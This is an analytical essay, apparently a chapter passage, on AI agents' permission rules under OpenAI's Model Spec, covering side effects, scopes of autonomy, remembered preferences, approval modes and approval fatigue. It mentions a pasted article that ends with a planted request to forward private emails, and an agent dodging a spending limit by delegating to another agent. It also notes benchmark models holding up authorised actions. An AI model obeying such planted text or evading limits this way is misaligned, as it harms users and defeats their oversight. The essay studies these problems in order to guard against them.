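In the latest revision, OpenAI moved its rule on side effects from Root to User level. Examples of side effects in the October 2025 version include buying tickets, sending emails, deleting files and passing sensitive data to a website (OpenAI, 2025). According to 日本時事新聞, under the new rule the model needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that would burden the user much more than the request naturally implies, or affect other people more negatively than social norms allow.

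In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) regrets the move but reports an assessment by the AI model Opus that it made no functional difference, given what users could already do. That seems right where only the user's own money is at risk, since the old rule already let a user agree to a larger budget. The case is harder when other people are affected, because a colleague who receives a blunt email hasn't agreed to anything, however specific the user's permission was. The Spec's separate principles on harm still apply, but they are unlikely to cover mere rudeness.

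Mowshowitz also compares the Spec with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. He says the Spec sets out principles and rules of action while the constitution emphasises character and virtue, and he thinks this difference has, if anything, grown. Both approaches would probably lead an assistant to ask before buying an expensive flight, since a conscientious assistant wouldn't spend a large sum on a guess. They are more likely to differ in how a user can check the result, because it is much easier to establish whether an agent had permission to buy a ticket than whether it showed good character in choosing one.

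### The London flight under the Spec

The October 2025 version told the model to assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and to avoid trivial questions. If a request was unclear, the model could make a safe guess and state its assumptions. When using tools, it had to be more cautious and minimise the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. In the earlier calculation, an agent similarly asked about the airport before buying a non-refundable ticket but not a refundable one.

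OpenAI also named three situations in which the model should lean towards asking before it did anything costly:

- The instruction doesn't fit what the user otherwise seems to want.
- The user may have made a mistake, such as leaving out a "not".
- It is unclear who wrote the instruction, as when a user pastes in an article that ends with a request to forward private emails.

The new version keeps a similar balance. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, says the model should disclose its assumption or ask when a matter is unclear, sensitive or expensive. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model should briefly explain the important trade-offs when several approaches are reasonable and the user would probably want to compare them.

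For someone who has typed "Book me a flight to London", the two versions together suggest the following.

| What the agent finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| A refundable £140 fare to Heathrow at a convenient time | Book it and mention that it assumed Heathrow |
| Only a non-refundable £310 fare, when £140 is normal | Ask for permission to buy that ticket |
| A return date earlier than the outbound date | Ask which date is wrong |
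| A fare-comparison page that wants the user's tax number | Look for another site |
| A cheap flight with a long stopover and a dearer direct one, for a user who likes to compare | Describe both in a sentence or two and let the user choose |

A £310 fare is clearly more than the request implied and a £150 fare clearly isn't, but a £220 fare is harder to judge. A phrase like "much more than the request implies" is a standard in Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit's sense, so the agent has to judge each case.

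Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples because several considerations all support the same answer, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. This criticism seems to apply to an example KIberblick describes, in which an agent pays a user's bills automatically but asks before paying one with changed bank details. Almost anyone would ask, since new bank details are a familiar sign of fraud. It would be more useful to know what the agent should do about an electricity bill with the usual bank details that is 40% higher than last month's. The meter reading could be wrong, but the weather could also have been cold, and the user set up automatic payment to avoid looking at such bills.

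The October 2025 version also prohibited the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI, so an agent comparing flights couldn't favour one to earn OpenAI a commission. This is stricter than the agency-law rule described earlier, under which an agent may profit if the principal consents after learning the material facts. But a user would struggle to tell whether the agent was following either rule, because both flights might look sensible.

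### Agreeing on limits before the work starts

For longer tasks, the October 2025 version required the agent and the user to share a clear understanding of what the agent could do on its own, which OpenAI called a scope of autonomy. The scope covered the smaller goals the agent could pursue, the time, money and data it could use, and when it had to stop for clarification or approval. OpenAI suggested recording the scope in a form that software could check, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost.

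In one of its examples, a user asks the assistant to book everything for a business trip from San Francisco to London from 15 to 18 March, with a hotel near Canary Wharf, through a saved travel account. The assistant first replies that it will look for non-stop flights, reserve three nights near Canary Wharf, arrange transfers, spend no more than $4,000 in total and finish within 24 hours. Then it asks whether to go ahead.

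The question is probably worth the half-minute it takes to answer, though it could look like over-asking after the user had said "book everything". An unwanted itinerary could waste thousands of dollars, and one message replaces separate requests to approve the flights, the hotel and the transfers.

The budget is a weaker part of the example, because the user never mentioned one. The assistant proposed $4,000, and a user who replies "yes" after glancing at the dates has authorised a figure that the assistant chose. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the user has formal authority but little real authority. The assistant could reduce the problem by checking prices first and writing, "This should cost about $2,600. I'll ask before going above $2,900." The user would then know the likely price, and the assistant would ask again if the price was unusually high.

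OpenAI's rule barred the agent from exceeding a scope the user had agreed to, even if doing so seemed to be in the user's interest. Suppose an itinerary saves five hours of travel but costs $4,050, which is over the user's spending limit. The agent has to ask, and if the user is asleep, the fare may disappear. The rule makes the agent more predictable at the risk of losses like this. That seems reasonable for a spending limit, since users can raise the limit but can't easily recover money that an agent has spent on a wrong guess about their interests.

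Every scope also had to include an expiry time, after which the agent would stop until the user confirmed a new scope. Any agents it passed work to had to follow the same limits and obey any later order to stop. According to Mowshowitz, the latest version adds a note that the model shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. A travel-booking agent with a £200 limit therefore couldn't ask a hotel agent with no limit to buy the flight as part of a package.

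OpenAI also warned against making the scope too narrow. Users who repeatedly have to confirm trivial actions may get used to confirming everything.

The same version gives an example of how choosing a gentler action can reduce the need for permission. A user asks the assistant to unsubscribe them from newsletters they don't read and delete six months of promotional emails. The assistant offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. OpenAI preferred actions that the assistant could reverse itself over ones that the user would have to reverse. Archiving an email fits this preference better than buying a refundable ticket that the user can cancel only by phoning the airline.

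### Remembered instructions

An assistant with a memory can avoid asking many questions, and the latest Spec has a new section on how to use what it remembers. According to 日本時事新聞, the model should carry over preferences and corrections from earlier conversations so that users don't have to repeat them, and it should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred. KIberblick adds that the model shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one, and that an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction at the same level or a higher one.

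Someone who once asked for an aisle seat after injuring a knee may want a window seat next time. Six earlier trips to Heathrow support a guess that the user wants Heathrow again, but an instruction such as "Gatwick this time" overrides that guess. This advice is sensible, but models may not follow it reliably, since they often mixed up personal and work preferences in the memory tests described earlier.

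One example closely resembles the midnight shopping rule. A user who once asked the assistant not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants to order a lava cake. According to 日本時事新聞, the Spec treats it as a violation either to order the cake straight away, which ignores the earlier request, or to refuse flatly, which makes too much of it. The assistant should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding.

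Asking whether this is an exception leaves the decision with the user, but it provides only a weak commitment, because the user wants the cake when they answer and can type "Yes, it's an exception" in two seconds. That is probably enough for a dessert, and a user who wants more help could ask for a compulsory half-hour delay. For the £180 headphones at 12:40 a.m., waiting until morning would protect the earlier decision better.

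The Spec takes a similar position on messages sent in anger. The model can mention that the user might regret an angry email and help them think it over. But in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI adds that the model's guess about what the user will eventually choose doesn't count as the user's choice. By the same reasoning, the agent can't buy the £310 fare just because it expects the user to agree.

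OpenAI has also added guidance on skills, which bears on McCord's worry that people will lose their judgment by delegating. If a request conflicts with a skill the user wants to develop, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let the user choose whether to hand over the task or work on it together. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model mustn't turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture, which should limit the paternalism of requiring people to choose that Sunstein criticises. However, the guidance applies only to skills that users say they want. Few people tell an assistant they want to get better at choosing cars, for example, so the guidance offers little protection against the gradual loss McCord describes.

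### Product settings as permission

Users give much of their permission through settings rather than conversation. Coding agents commonly offer several approval modes. In the strictest, the agent asks before each action that could change something. With a permission list, it asks only about actions the user hasn't approved in advance. In an automatic mode, it acts without asking. If the user goes to lunch, an agent in the strictest mode stops at its first request, and one with a permission list stops when it needs something that isn't on the list. An agent in automatic mode may have finished by the time the user gets back, or may have spent an hour on the wrong task.

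OpenAI treated such settings as one way of agreeing on a scope. In its example, a user asks ChatGPT to fix a memory leak while the option to apply code changes automatically is on, and the assistant edits the code directly and then explains what it changed. A user who turned the option on has clearly authorised this, but the permission is more doubtful if the option was on by default, because leaving a default unchanged is weak evidence of what someone wants. The assistant could resolve the doubt by asking, the first time it edits a file, "Shall I make changes directly from now on?"

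Personal agents need broader permissions because they work in more areas of a user's life. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Dots, always-on agents that each have their own computer and work in the apps a user chooses to connect. Users give a Dot goals and define what it can do on its own. They can also add Custom Rules, and a separate check runs before a Dot acts.

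Custom Rules help people who know what they want to forbid. Everyone else depends on OpenAI's defaults, so these matter more than the number of options. A user who has connected an email account but never written a rule may not have considered whether asking the assistant to "Sort out the party" includes emailing forty guests.

Models in *DelegationBench* tend to ask for permission less often while working than when judging a proposed action, and the separate check could help with this. If a model makes the check, it judges each action as it is proposed, without having to remember mid-task that it might need permission. But *SteerBench-Work* found that models judging proposed actions also tend to hold up authorised ones. If the check sent every doubtful case to the user, an always-on agent could end up asking questions constantly.

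Expiry dates are also harder to apply to an always-on agent. Permission to book one trip can end after 24 hours, but a Dot that manages someone's travel continuously needs lasting permission. It would be safer for parts of that permission to expire at different times. For example, the Dot might monitor fares indefinitely but need fresh approval every few months to spend money.

### What frequent approval means

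A company that records how people respond to permission requests will probably find that they approve nearly all of them. People may do this because the agent has earned their trust by asking for sensible things, or because they are tired of the requests and have stopped reading them. The company can't tell which from the approval rate alone.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, including 200 that users would refuse if they read them. At first, users read 90% of the requests and approve the rest unread. Later, the approval rate rises. The table compares two possible reasons for the rise, using invented numbers.

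| | Requests users would refuse if they read them | Share they read | Approval rate | Unwanted actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 200 | 90% | 98.2% | 20 |
| Later, if the agent has improved | 60 | 90% | 99.5% | 6 |
| Later, if users have tired | 200 | 27% | 99.5% | 146 |

Users refuse 54 of 10,000 requests in both later cases, so a company that saw only the approvals couldn't tell whether unwanted actions had fallen by more than two-thirds or risen sevenfold.

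The choice of an automatic mode is just as ambiguous. One user may switch it on after months of good results, keep watching the agent's work, and interrupt when something looks wrong. Another may switch it on because the approval requests were annoying and then never look again. The first user has stopped approving actions in advance and instead supervises the work as it happens. Interruptions would be a sign of that supervision, but their absence could mean either that the agent made no mistakes or that nobody was watching.

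Approving requests without reading them can be reasonable. If reading a request takes ten seconds and putting right an unwanted purchase takes half an hour, reading saves time only if more than about one request in 180 is unwanted. A user whose agent makes one unwanted request in 500 can sensibly stop reading, though the agent could then stop asking and send a weekly report instead. If a mistake would take fifty hours to repair, reading saves time even when only one request in 10,000 is unwanted. Trust and fatigue can both lead people to approve requests unread, but people who have thought about the risks should still read requests where a mistake would take a long time to repair.

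Asking about trivial actions can make users less likely to stop the actions they would refuse, as OpenAI feared. Suppose an agent asks about 20 important actions a month, two of which the user would refuse. If the user reads 90% of the requests, they stop 1.8 unwanted actions on average. If the agent also asks about 180 trivial actions, and the user then reads only 40% of all requests, they stop only 0.8.

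Approvals are also hard to interpret in the user study described earlier, in which participants let agents go beyond their original requests. Some may not have read the agent's questions carefully. Others may have read them and decided the extra action was useful, which is a good reason for an agent to ask. Comparing the approved action with the original request can't separate these groups, because people may change their minds after making a request.

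### Telling trust from fatigue

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the number of requests and the agent's record. Participants would use an agent on a test account with no real money. Some would see three trivial requests and others thirty, and within each group the agent would make a few visible mistakes for some people and none for the rest. The agent would then ask everyone to approve a flight on the wrong date. If fatigue is the main cause, people who have seen thirty requests should miss the error more often, whatever the agent's record. If trust is the main cause, people who have seen the agent work perfectly should miss it more often, even after only three requests.

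Such an experiment would still need to vary the stakes. People who overlook a wrong date on a £20 train ticket may be sensibly saving effort, but that explanation is much less plausible if they also overlook one on a £2,000 flight. Participants who know they are in a study might also read more carefully than usual, so a short experiment would probably underestimate fatigue.

Records from real use can provide weaker evidence. A person who reads four words a second needs 15 seconds for a 60-word request, so an approval after half a second was almost certainly unread. A slow approval proves much less, since the user may have been doing something else. Comparing the same person's response times across requests would be more informative. Someone who approves routine file edits in a second but takes twenty seconds over a deletion is still paying attention to what they approve, while someone who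 takes a second over both may not be.

Companies could also ask users the next day whether they would approve the same action again. This would reveal some bad approvals, but regret is an unreliable measure of how well people decided. A user may regret buying a ticket because the fare fell overnight, although buying it was reasonable at the time. Another may be happy with a hotel because they never learned that the agent had passed over a better one at the same price. To judge the decision, researchers would need more than a log of approvals and refusals. They would need to know what the user wanted, which alternatives the agent had found, and what it told the user about them when it asked for approval.
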